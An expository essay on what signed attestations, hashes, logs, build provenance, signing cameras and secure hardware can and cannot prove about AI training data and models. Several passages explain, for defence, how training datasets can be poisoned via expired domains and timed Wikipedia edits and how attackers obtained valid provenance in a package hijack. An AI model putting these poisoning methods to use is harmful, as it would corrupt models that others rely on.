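# What integrity attestations can and cannot establish about AI training claims

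## The parts of a signed training claim

An integrity attestation is a signed statement, which other people can check, that some data, a model file or a computation is unaltered and came from a stated source. Software makers have long published such statements so that customers can tell whether the program they download is the one the maker released. AI developers have begun to do the same for models, where there is more to verify. A trained model is a large file of numbers. Training software adjusts those numbers step by step until the model's answers on a set of examples are close to the ones the developer wants, and the finished file doesn't list the examples. A buyer who wants to know which examples the developer used, whether anyone gave permission for them, or whether the model works depends heavily on the developer's own account. Training claims are statements about how a model was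 made, what data it was trained on, what permission the developer had to use that data, or what the model can do, and a signature supports some of these claims much better than others.

### Six claims in one statement

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy a model that reads chest X-rays. The firm selling it provides a signed statement that it trained the model on 100,000 listed images and nothing else, that the labels are correct, that the patients consented, and that the model detects pneumonia with 94% sensitivity and 94% specificity. The model learns from each image and its label, which is either "pneumonia" or "normal". Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it clears.

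The statement is one file with one signature, but it contains six claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

| Claim | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| File claim | The image files and the model file are unaltered | Integrity |
| Run claim | The model came from this training run on these images | In between |
| Exclusivity claim | Nothing else went into the training | In between |
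| Label claim | The labels are right | Semantic |
| Consent claim | The patients' consent was valid for this use | Semantic |
| Performance claim | Sensitivity and specificity are both 94% | Semantic |

An integrity claim is a claim that data or a record is unaltered and comes from a stated source. Some writers call it "syntactic" because anyone can test it by comparing bytes, without knowing what the bytes mean. A semantic claim concerns what the data mean or how they relate to the world. For example, if image 4,017 is labeled "pneumonia", comparing bytes can test the integrity claim that the label is unchanged since signing, but not the semantic claim that the patient had pneumonia. The run claim and the exclusivity claim fit neither description well, for reasons that depend on how hashes and signatures work.

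### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one pixel of an X-ray gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The firm can therefore identify its 100,000 images by a list of hashes that takes up 3.2 megabytes. An auditor with access to the images can recompute every hash and compare the results with the list.

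A match is only as trustworthy as the list, though. *Caleta* (2026), a paper on running language models reproducibly on one's own machine, notes that the security of a SHA-256 comparison depends on where the expected hash came from. Someone who can both swap an image and edit the list can replace the expected hash so that the two still match.

A digital signature protects the list. The firm generates two linked numbers, a secret key that it keeps and a public key that it hands out. Signing software combines the secret key with a message *m* and produces a signature *s*. Checking software takes the public key, the message and the signature and gives a yes or a no:

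Sign(secret key, *m*) → *s*

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) → yes or no

The answer is yes only if someone applied the matching secret key to exactly that message. If even one character of the firm's statement is changed, the answer is no. According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview by the US standards agency NIST, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature to demonstrate to a third party who signed, a property called non-repudiation. The signature cannot make a claim true, but it is still useful to the hospital because the firm will find it hard to deny having vouched for the labels if they turn out to be wrong.

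A successful check, then, establishes only that the holder of this key signed exactly these bytes. Even for that, the hospital must know that the public key belongs to the firm, the firm must have kept the secret key secret, and the mathematics behind the signature must be sound. The last condition has become a real concern. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods, but they wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards include two signature methods, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, which the US Secretary of Commerce approved in August 2024. A firm whose statement must stay checkable for years has good reason to use one of them.

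### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the source of the usual names for the roles in attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2023 for information, not as a standard. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, usually values already known to be good, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to let a laptop onto a network.

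RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) explains the arrangement using a passport application. The citizen is the attester, and the birth certificate submitted with the application is the evidence. The passport office is the verifier, the passport is its result, and the immigration desk is the relying party. In the X-ray case, the firm is the attester, a security company hired by the hospital could be the verifier, and the hospital is the relying party. The RFC mostly deals with devices as attesters, but the roles also apply to a firm that signs a statement. One entity may hold several roles. A hospital with a capable IT department can verify the evidence itself. The firm could also verify its own evidence, but then the hospital would have no independent check on it.

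The six claims begin to differ in the reference values they require. For the file claim, the verifier needs a list of hashes, and the signed list is enough. For the label claim, the verifier would need a list of correct diagnoses from a source other than the firm, and a hospital that had such a list would have little need for the firm's signature. RFC 9334 is deliberately neutral about the content of claims, so an attester can send "the labels are correct" through the same process as a hash, but the value of the result depends on what the verifier had to compare it with. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of verifying that systems are in a good state "(for some value of 'good')".

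They also separate trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a choice one party makes about another, while trustworthiness is a quality of the other party that may inform the choice. The hospital can use a valid signature to identify the firm it would be trusting, but it still has to find out whether the firm reads X-rays carefully.

### Authenticated does not imply true

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, put the gap into symbols. Their subject is AI agents that keep a long-term memory and later present its contents as fact, but the logic applies to any store of signed claims. Let *v* be a stored claim and φ(*v*) the proposition it carries. Let *h* be the current state of the store, and κ the policy that lays down which evidence counts. With ⇏ for "does not imply", they write:

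Admitted(*v*, *h*) ⇏ True(φ(*v*))

Authenticated(*v*) ⇏ True(φ(*v*))

Supported(*v*, *h*; κ) ⇏ True(φ(*v*))

¬Supported(*v*, *h*; κ) ⇏ ¬True(φ(*v*))

"Admitted" means that the claim is in the store, "authenticated" that cryptography confirms its recorded origin, and "supported" that it meets the policy's demands for evidence. He and Yu assume these four lines in their model without proving them, but one counterexample is enough to prove each, and the X-ray firm's labels can illustrate all four. If a radiologist clicks the wrong box for image 4,017, and the firm adds the label to its list and signs the list, the label is admitted and authenticated but false. If the firm's policy requires two radiologists to agree, and both misread the same faint shadow, the label is supported but false. If another image never gets its second reading but the first radiologist was right, its label is true but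 unsupported.

A signature can still be evidence that a claim is true. The symbol ⇏ means only that the signature doesn't guarantee it. If a hospital knows that the firm's signed statements have usually been accurate, it has some reason to believe a new one.

The hospital should not count the same evidence twice, however. He and Yu describe a failure they call false corroboration, in which several records from one source look like a consensus. They treat two claims as independent only if each traces back to at least one source that the policy recognizes and they share no such source. By that test, a signed image list, a signed model description and a signed sales statement from the same firm count as one source, even if the hospital verifies every signature.

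He and Yu also tested their rules on 24 cases, 19 of which included an unsafe claim proposed for release. Their method let none of the 19 through unqualified, while a simpler rule based on source tags let through 18. Because they wrote the cases by hand to exercise their own rules, the score is weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice. The comparison still illustrates that knowing the source alone gives little protection.

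*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also treats performance as outside what an attestation can establish. It proposes that a machine attest which model scored a set of grant applications. A badly trained model that runs consistently would then produce poor scores with valid attestations.

### Why the run and exclusivity claims lie in between

In the run claim, the firm states that a particular computation took place, with the listed images as input and the model file as output. A signature over the image list and the model file shows only that the key holder had both hashes at the time of signing. The firm could have obtained the model elsewhere. *Attestream* (2026), for example, describes a system in which customers who receive a stream of data must register the hash of a model they trained on it before more data arrives. The contract can confirm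 that a customer registered a hash, but a customer who trained nothing can register a junk hash for the price of a transaction fee.

Unlike the label claim, the run claim is about operations on bytes. Somebody with the images, code, settings and starting numbers could in principle repeat the run, or check a proof of it, without knowing what pneumonia is. Randomness makes this harder, because two runs of the same recipe rarely end in exactly the same numbers. For this reason *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls it infeasible "even in principle" to verify a model's numbers against its training pipeline. That seems too strong. *SciCheck* (2026) builds on a method in which the verifier re-runs parts of a training log and compares the results with saved versions of the model, so a full and exact repeat is not the only option. But *SciCheck* also reports that most integrity tools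 for machine learning check the data and not the training process, so a firm could pass most available checks and have established only its file claim.

The exclusivity claim also concerns bytes, but these are supposed to be absent, and an unlisted image has no hash for the verifier to compare. *Training Witnesses* (2026) observes that statistical methods for tracing training data can usually answer only the question "is data X used?", and offers a way to answer "is data X not used?" as well. The firm's claim is broader because it covers every possible X outside the list, including files the verifier has no reason to suspect exist. To test it, a verifier needs a complete record of what entered the training and some reason to think that nothing entered unrecorded.

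*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes binding training claims to the hash of the finished model. The claims cover the identifiers and versions of the datasets, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the computing hardware, and the times and logs of the run. All of these describe how the model was made. The list does not include correct labels, valid consent or clinical accuracy, and the paper explains that it focuses on claims that can be recorded and bound to a run.

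### Older versions of the distinction

Archivists have long used this distinction. Duranti and MacNeil trace it to diplomatics, which scholars developed in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to prove that documents were reliable and authentic. In Luciana Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), a record is authentic when it is the document it claims to be. It is reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it is evidence of, the way an official treats a sound certificate of citizenship as the citizenship itself. A medieval seal and a locked chest could preserve a charter's authenticity but not add to its reliability, which came from the people who issued it.

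For Duranti, a record's reliability depends on how complete it is and how tightly its makers controlled its creation. Sealing or time-stamping an e-mail that was dashed off without any set form or procedure does not make it reliable. She thought her contemporaries were wrong to focus on guarding the integrity of electronic records while producing "the sloppiest records creation ever in the history of record making". Her questions also apply to the X-ray labels: who wrote each one, how soon after the scan, with what competence, and with what duty to get it right? Hashing the label file does not help answer any of them. Even good answers would not make the labels certain to be true, since Duranti holds only that readers may *presume* the truth of a record that is both reliable and authentic.

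Computer security researchers reached a similar conclusion by drawing on accounting. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a model of the data security that businesses need. Users may change trusted data only through approved procedures, and each procedure must take the database from one valid state to another. A database that starts out valid therefore stays valid. But "valid" here can mean only that the books balance, not that the goods are in the storeroom. At a workshop that October, a working group wanted the model's periodic check to balance the inventory records and then count what is in the bins (Katzke and Ruthberg, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, 1989).

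Clark and Wilson agreed in their reply and admitted that their paper had not discussed the second part, which is hard to formalize because the counting happens outside the computer. Their main safeguard was to divide each task among several people, so that no one person could leave the system "internally consistent but divergent from the real world". The working group added that two people who repeat the same step protect less well than two who reach the result by different methods. With X-rays, a second clerk who retypes the radiologist's labels will catch typing errors, but catching a wrong diagnosis takes something like a laboratory test or a later examination of the patient.

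Clark and Wilson also noted that their model handles forecasts badly, such as those of the weather or of elections, which can't be checked against reality until later. The X-ray firm's performance claim is partly a forecast. The firm can count its model's hits and misses on past patients, but the hospital wants to know how the model will perform on next winter's patients, which nobody can measure yet.

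## How hashes, signatures and logs tie a file to a statement

The file claim is the easiest of the X-ray firm's six claims to support, and the methods for doing so are decades old. The other five depend on it, because a statement about labels or consent is of little use to the hospital if nobody can tell which files it refers to.

### From 100,000 images to one hash

The firm has a folder of labeled images and must first decide what to hash. If it hashes only the images, someone can later swap two labels without changing any hash. Each hash should therefore cover an image and its label together.

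The firm could sign the resulting list of 100,000 hashes as it stands, but then anyone who wanted to check one image would need the whole 3.2-megabyte list. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, avoids this. Software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 50,000 hashes. It does the same to those, carrying up any hash without a partner, and continues until one hash is left, the root:

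entry = H(image, label)

parent = H(left child, right child)

With 100,000 entries, this takes 17 rounds, because 2¹⁶ is only 65,536 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The root is only 32 bytes long, but changing one pixel of one X-ray changes that image's entry and every hash above it, including the root.

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether image 4,017 belongs to the set. The firm sends the image, its label and the 17 neighboring hashes on the path to the root. The auditor hashes the image and label, joins the result to the first neighbor and hashes again, then repeats this step with each remaining neighbor and compares the final hash with the root. The neighbors take up 17 × 32 = 544 bytes, and doubling the dataset would add one 32-byte hash. A clinic that contributed a single X-ray can use the same kind of proof to confirm that its image is in the set without seeing the other 99,999.

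If the firm sorts the entries by hash, it can also show that a particular entry is *not* on the list by producing the two adjacent entries it would fall between. An auditor must first confirm that the whole list is in order. Even then, the proof shows only that the entry is missing from the list, and the firm may still have trained on the data.

### Signing, dating and publishing the root

The firm now uses one signature to sign the root, the hash of the model file and the text of its statement. Because the firm sets the date on that signature itself, it gets a more reliable date from a timestamping service. The firm sends the service a hash of the signed statement, and the service adds the time from its own clock and signs both. If the timestamp reads March 1 and training began on March 3, the firm had fixed its list before training.

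A firm could also sign two lists, one for the hospital and a longer one for a regulator, and both signatures would be valid. Public append-only logs make this harder to hide. Such a log is a Merkle tree with entries in order of arrival, and its operator regularly signs the latest root. The operator can prove that a given entry is in the log, and that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so nobody has removed or rewritten an entry in between. Even with a billion entries, proving that one of them is present takes only about 30 hashes. Browser makers have relied on such logs for years to catch wrongly issued website certificates, in a system called certificate transparency.

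Anyone can log a false statement as easily as a true one. But logging makes the firm's second list visible if the regulator and the hospital both require logged statements and somebody looks for duplicates. The log's operator could also cheat by showing different logs to different readers, so outside parties need to compare the roots they receive.

### Which fields a system measures

Software developers have standard formats and tools for making these links. The open framework in-toto records the steps that produced a file. An in-toto attestation lists the file's name and hash, the type of statement, and the statement itself. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets developers sign files without having to protect a key for years. The developer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that account for ten minutes, and a public log called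 Rekor records the signature. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, such as datasets, software and settings.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes combining hashes, signatures and logs. Its training claims would be in-toto statements signed through Sigstore. Six further "release claims" about how to use the finished model safely would go into a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format. Before a model enters a company's systems, a checkpoint would examine the evidence and allow, quarantine or block the model. The four-page proposal includes a plan for testing the checkpoint but no results yet.

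Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a working prototype for part of this in *AIBoMGen*, a training platform that writes the bill of materials itself. They contrast it with model cards, which developers write by hand for the pages where they publish models, and with a tool that compiles bills of materials from such pages and so can't detect errors in them. On AIBoMGen, a developer uploads data, a model and settings but cannot run any code. The platform trains the model in a fixed procedure, hashes the inputs and outputs, links them in an in-toto record and signs the result. Producing the record took under 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

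The X-ray firm could in principle use the platform, which handles image classification, but it would have to give up its own training scripts. The platform accepts only approved procedures written for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this restriction in exchange for the guarantee, since a developer who could run code during training could also falsify the record.

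The two schemes mix fields that a system can measure with fields that a person types in. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* mostly does not specify who fills in each field, so the entries for its claims describe what a training system or scanner could measure.

| Record | Field | Measured or typed in |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Hashes of dataset and starting model | Measured, on the files the developer uploads |
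| AIBoMGen | Passes through the data, batch size, software library | Typed in, but the platform trains with these values |
| AIBoMGen | Software environment, use of computing resources | Measured |
| AIBoMGen | Trained model, performance figures, logs | Measured, though the figures depend on the developer's labels |
| AIBoMGen | Known security flaws in the environment | Measured by a scanner |
| Training claim | Data | Hashes measurable; dataset names and sampling policy typed in |
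| Training claim | Code and configuration | Measurable |
| Training claim | Software environment | Measurable |
| Training claim | Training settings | Typed in, unless the system copies them from the run |
| Training claim | Computing hardware | Measurable |
| Training claim | Times, logs, hash of the output | Measurable, if the machine's clock is right |
| Release claim | Name, version, hash | Hash measurable; name and version typed in |
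| Release claim | File format | Typed in, but the recipient can check it |
| Release claim | Whether custom code comes with the model | Typed in; a scanner can check part of it |
| Release claim | Malware scan results | Measured by a scanner |
| Release claim | Test results | Measurable, on tests the developer chooses |
| Release claim | Permissions the model needs | Typed in |

Here, "measured" means only that AIBoMGen hashes whatever the firm uploads. AIBoMGen acknowledges that poisoned data would pass if it were well formed. It also suggests that the bill of materials could record data consent and licensing as "explicit, verifiable fields". A verifier could confirm that nobody had changed such a field since the platform signed it, but not that what the firm entered was true.

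### When the list holds links instead of files

The X-ray firm stores its images on its own disks. Many large datasets instead consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads their own copies of the images. An address only names a file, so the file can change while the address stays the same.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could exploit this. Internet domains expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one next can put any picture at the listed address. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the about 400 million images it lists. Earlier studies had found that poisoning that share of a dataset could be enough to plant errors in a model. In a test on their own machines, the researchers replaced 1,000 images and trained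 a model on the result. It then misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of trials.

The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them and counted the requests. These came from more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

Hashes stop this attack. If the publisher lists the hash of each image as first collected, the user's software can discard any download that doesn't match. The publisher of LAION-5B, a later list of more than five billion images, had released hashes of the addresses and captions, but these don't help because addresses and captions stay the same when the picture changes.

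Hashes also don't stop the other attack in the study, in which someone alters a page just before the publisher copies it. Wikipedia released snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict, usually to within about half an hour, when it would reach a given article. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before the copy stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, leaving aside defenses such as blocking the attacker's internet address. Every user who checked the hash of such a snapshot would get a match, even though the snapshot contained the malicious edits.

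Wikipedia could reduce this risk by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. According to the study's figures, editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The X-ray firm faces the same risk on a small scale. If someone tampers with the folder the night before the firm hashes it, the signed list will accurately record the tampered images.

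After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no such hashes. Two older collections of face photographs had hashes at the time of the study, but most of the popular download scripts for these collections did not check them.

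LAION (2024), the nonprofit behind the LAION datasets, credits the study for the hashes it computed in March 2023. After a Stanford researcher found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, LAION compared those hashes with lists from child-protection groups and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. To keep new images out of the cleaned dataset, LAION relies on MD5, an older hash. Researchers have known since 2004 how to make two files with the same MD5 hash. Matching the hash of a picture somebody else made is still impractical, but an attacker who supplied the original picture could have prepared a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash.

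Sites that host the files themselves have an easier task. When jwkirchenbauer asked in *File checksums* for hashes to check a large download, an employee of the hosting site Hugging Face replied that it already stores each large file under its SHA-256 hash. Publishers also still release lists of links, and LAION's *Open by default* describes a collection with 1.3 billion video addresses.

### Harmless changes and movable names

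Hash checks reject more harmlessly altered files as a dataset ages. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. Discarding every mismatch would remove about 60% of the images still available, though nearly all of them had presumably changed for innocent reasons.

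If the hospital's archive re-compresses an X-ray or corrects a misspelled name in the file, the file no longer matches the firm's list of hashes, even though a radiologist would see the same lungs. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would preserve more of these matches, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match one. Keeping the original files is safer for medical images.

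Developers often fetch a model by a name and a label such as "latest", which the publisher can move to a different file at any time. If the firm's statement refers to "the chest model, latest version", the hospital may run a model that the statement never covered. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* therefore ties each claim to the hash of the model file. The hospital still has to compute the hash of the file it installs.

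### Stolen keys and ageing cryptography

Anyone who steals the firm's secret key can sign a new list that passes every check. AIBoMGen signs all its records with one key, so a single theft would put every record from the platform in doubt. The AIBoMGen paper recommends keeping keys in tamper-resistant hardware and replacing them regularly, and it leaves Sigstore and its log for future work. Sigstore's certificates last ten minutes, so a stolen key is of little use, but someone who takes over the developer's account can still sign. If the firm checks a public log, it can at least notice signatures it never made.

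A forger may be able to compute a signer's secret key instead of stealing it. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can compute the secret key. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, factored RSA-896, a challenge number 896 bits long. The previous public record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reported Weis's view that many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Signers today normally use keys of 2,048 bits or more, so old signatures are at risk first.

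Newer methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that another of its models, working with a researcher, had seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the next day. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone could confirm the result by running the attack against a weaker version of HAWK for a few hours and seeing it recover keys and sign chosen messages. No production system relied on HAWK, but a firm that had adopted it early would have had to sign everything again.

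The weaknesses behind the December 5 joint statement affect cryptography that people already use. US agencies had disclosed them three days earlier and, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The affected methods remain unnamed, so a hospital with a conventionally signed statement can't tell whether its signature depends on one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

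The post-quantum standards are the obvious alternative, but there is some doubt about one of them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that results from Anthropic weaken the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the signature method in FIPS 204. The company sees no practical break but is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. The method in FIPS 205 relies only on hash functions, so a firm that expects its statement to matter for decades could sign with both. According to Otto, the US National Security Agency advises giving as much weight to being able to replace a method as to its strength.

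The firm has to replace a signature method before it is broken, because a break casts doubt on old signatures as well as new ones. Someone who can compute the firm's secret key in 2035 can sign a different image list and date it 2026. If the firm logged its real list in 2026, and outsiders kept copies of the log's roots from that year, the forged list will be missing from the log. The firm can also sign the old record again with a newer method and log that signature, provided it does this before the old method fails.

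## What the attesting machine can and cannot observe

Signatures and logs preserve a mistyped dataset name just as they would a correct one. One remedy is to have a machine write the record as events happen, as AIBoMGen does for training runs, so that the record depends less on people's memory or honesty.

A machine can record only what reaches it, such as the files it loads, the light that falls on its sensor or the program it starts. It has no information about what happened to those files before they arrived or who has opened its case. In 2025 and 2026, attackers or researchers obtained valid signatures on misleading records from build platforms, cameras and secure processors, all of which sign records automatically.

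### A valid record of a hijacked build

A build platform follows a developer's build instructions to turn source code, and any outside packages it relies on, into a file for release. The platform then hashes the file and signs a provenance record, which lists the hash, the platform, the location of the source code and the release procedure. The X-ray firm might use such a platform to release its training software or the program that runs the model at the hospital.

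On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes open-source tools for web developers. All 84 had valid provenance. According to SLSA, a project that sets graded security requirements for build platforms, the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's official release process by way of storage that the process shared with less trusted jobs. That code could use the temporary credential that identifies the release process, and the attackers used the credential to sign through Sigstore and publish under TanStack's name. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI developer Mistral.

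The provenance correctly listed the platform, source repository and release procedure, and SLSA calls these entries accurate. But users would naturally and wrongly conclude that the packages were built from TanStack's published source code. If the X-ray firm's training software had included one of these packages, the firm could have signed a correct list of its software and still run an attacker's code during training.

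### What stronger isolation would have changed

SLSA disputes reports that the malicious packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". The packages came through npm, the main JavaScript registry, whose built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The two levels differ mainly in how well the platform separates one build from another.

| | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the build runs | On a hosted platform | On a hosted platform that isolates each build |
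| Can one build affect another? | Possibly | No, not even through shared storage |
| Can the build reach the signing secrets? | Possibly | No |
| Whom the user has to trust | Every developer who can influence the build | The platform |

Level 2 still protects against impostor packages. An attacker who registers one can't produce provenance from the genuine source repository, so a user who checks for that provenance will reject the package. The TanStack attackers got around this check by taking over the genuine release process.

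SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack. Level 3 forbids a build from planting false entries in storage that another build uses, influencing the environment of a later build, or reaching the platform's secrets, and the TanStack attack did all three. SLSA is defending its own standard, but anyone can check its argument against the published rules and the course of the attack, and it holds up. The attack is therefore poor evidence against provenance in general, because the packages came from a platform that had never guaranteed the missing isolation. AIBoMGen closes the same gap with a broader restriction, refusing to run any code from its customers.

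Level 3 has its own limits, which SLSA acknowledges. On GitHub, which hosted TanStack's builds, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared release procedure that they don't write themselves, so people who use their software must trust whoever controls that procedure. SLSA also doesn't cover whether a project gives outsiders' code too many privileges, which is how the TanStack attack began.

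Most importantly, a build platform can't tell whether the code it runs is the code the producer meant to run. If a reviewer approves a malicious change, a Level 3 platform will build it faithfully and sign accurate provenance. According to SLSA, once hostile code runs inside a trusted release process, no rule about the resulting attestations can repair the damage. A user who accepted only packages from TanStack's usual platform and release procedure would have accepted the malicious ones.

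Evidence from outside the build can catch some of what the platform misses. Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure because one of the project's tests had found a problem. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. The newest version of the SLSA standard also covers source code, with records of who made a change and whether it passed the required reviews. An attacker who took over the repository would then also have to get past the reviewers.

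Independent groups can also build the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. If the same source normally produces the same file, a package with planted code would differ from a clean rebuild. The X-ray firm could have its software checked this way, but its model would be harder to check because training involves randomness.

### Cameras that sign their photographs

A build platform starts with files that somebody has already made, whereas a signing camera creates the file from a scene, so it might seem able to attest to something in the world. These attestations usually use Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members.

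A Content Credential consists of assertions, a claim and a digital signature. The assertions are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time of capture or any edits. The claim gathers the assertions and connects them to the signer, and the signature makes any later change detectable. The standard defines 20 kinds of assertion and requires two. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the credential to the file, typically with a hash. When someone inserts one picture into another, the software checks the inserted picture's credential and records the result in the new picture's credential.

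Anyone can generate a key and sign a photograph, so software that checks signatures also needs a list of signers to accept. C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for signers' keys. A camera maker that wants its pictures to be accepted needs certificates from an authority on the list. Each certificate also records how well the maker's product protects its keys and data.

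*C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) states that credentials do not judge whether the provenance data are true. A successful check means that the data are well formed, untampered with and signed by someone the trust list covers. World Privacy Forum's independent review, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, also notes that C2PA does not fact-check the information in a file. It quotes assertions such as "Digital capture sampled from real life". Software adds such statements automatically, so a viewer relies on the camera to add this one only when it is true.

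A viewer can infer little from a missing credential. C2PA acknowledges that social media sites routinely remove or corrupt credentials when they resize pictures. Anyone who collects training images from the web will therefore find many genuine photographs without credentials.

### A genuine key and an AI-generated picture

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in a software update on August 27, 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around them within days. The camera can overlay a new exposure on a stored picture. Horshack took a picture on a Z6 III without credentials, then used a Z6 III with credentials to overlay it with an exposure made with the lens cap on. The second camera signed the combined picture even though it had contributed only a black frame, and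 the picture passed a public checking tool.

In the following weeks he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed file was a direct digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen.

Horshack got a valid signature from a genuine key without breaking the cryptography, because the camera's software treated a stored picture as if it had come through the lens. PetaPixel suggested that the camera could either refuse unsigned pictures in this mode or stop signing multiple exposures. The flaw was therefore a mistake in one product that a more careful design would have avoided.

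Nikon suspended the service on September 5, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). It later revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of honest photographers who had used the feature. But revocation works only if the tool used to verify a picture checks for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported that the available tools did not do so by default, so the pug picture continued to pass. With that check turned on, the picture correctly failed. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to turn the check on by default.

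Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. A hospital that receives signed X-rays has the same problem, since its software must check both that each signature matches and that the certificate is still valid.

The enthusiast site Nikon Rumors reported in *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) that Nikon's service was still disabled on August 25, 2026, nearly a year after the suspension. The site's *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), from October 14, lists changes related to lenses, exposure and autofocus, but none to Content Credentials.

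Even a camera without Nikon's flaw can sign a photograph of a picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a service on sale in December 2026, records whether the subject was three-dimensional. That rules out a flat screen but not a staged scene, and Sony notes that its report "does not verify whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

An X-ray machine could sign its images in the same way. The X-ray firm could then show that an image came from a particular detector on a particular day, which would be good evidence that it was not AI-generated. If a technician had selected the wrong patient's name before the scan, the machine would sign that name too. The detector also has no information about the diagnosis, which a radiologist makes later.

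### How secure hardware attests to a program

Secure hardware is a processor that isolates a computation and signs a measurement of the code it runs. Cloud customers use it to keep the owner of a rented server from reading or changing their work. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), such hardware can attest that it ran the code the customer wanted.

Suppose that the X-ray firm trains its model on a server of this kind and the hospital's security company acts as verifier. Before the training program starts, the processor hashes the program and its initial settings. The result is the measurement. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the challenge, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The processor then signs a report with an attestation key, which is supposed never to leave the hardware:

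report = Sign(attestation key, measurement, challenge, platform status)

The platform status includes the version of the processor's security software, so a verifier can reject machines with known flaws. The verifier checks the signature by following a chain of certificates back to the chip's maker. Finally, it compares the measurement with a reference value, here the hash of the approved program. If the two match and the hardware is sound, a genuine processor loaded exactly that program.

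As with the list of image hashes, what a match shows depends on who supplied the reference value. If the verifier read the program's source code, built the program itself and hashed it, a match shows that the code it read is the code that ran. If the firm supplied the hash, a match shows only that the firm's program ran, whatever that program does. The initial measurement doesn't cover images that the program reads later, which enter the report only if the program hashes them and adds the result.

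A match also doesn't establish that the program behaves well, as Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz argued in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004). Each bug fix produces a new hash, so a verifier would have to keep a list of every acceptable version for every type of machine, and a listed version could still contain a serious bug.

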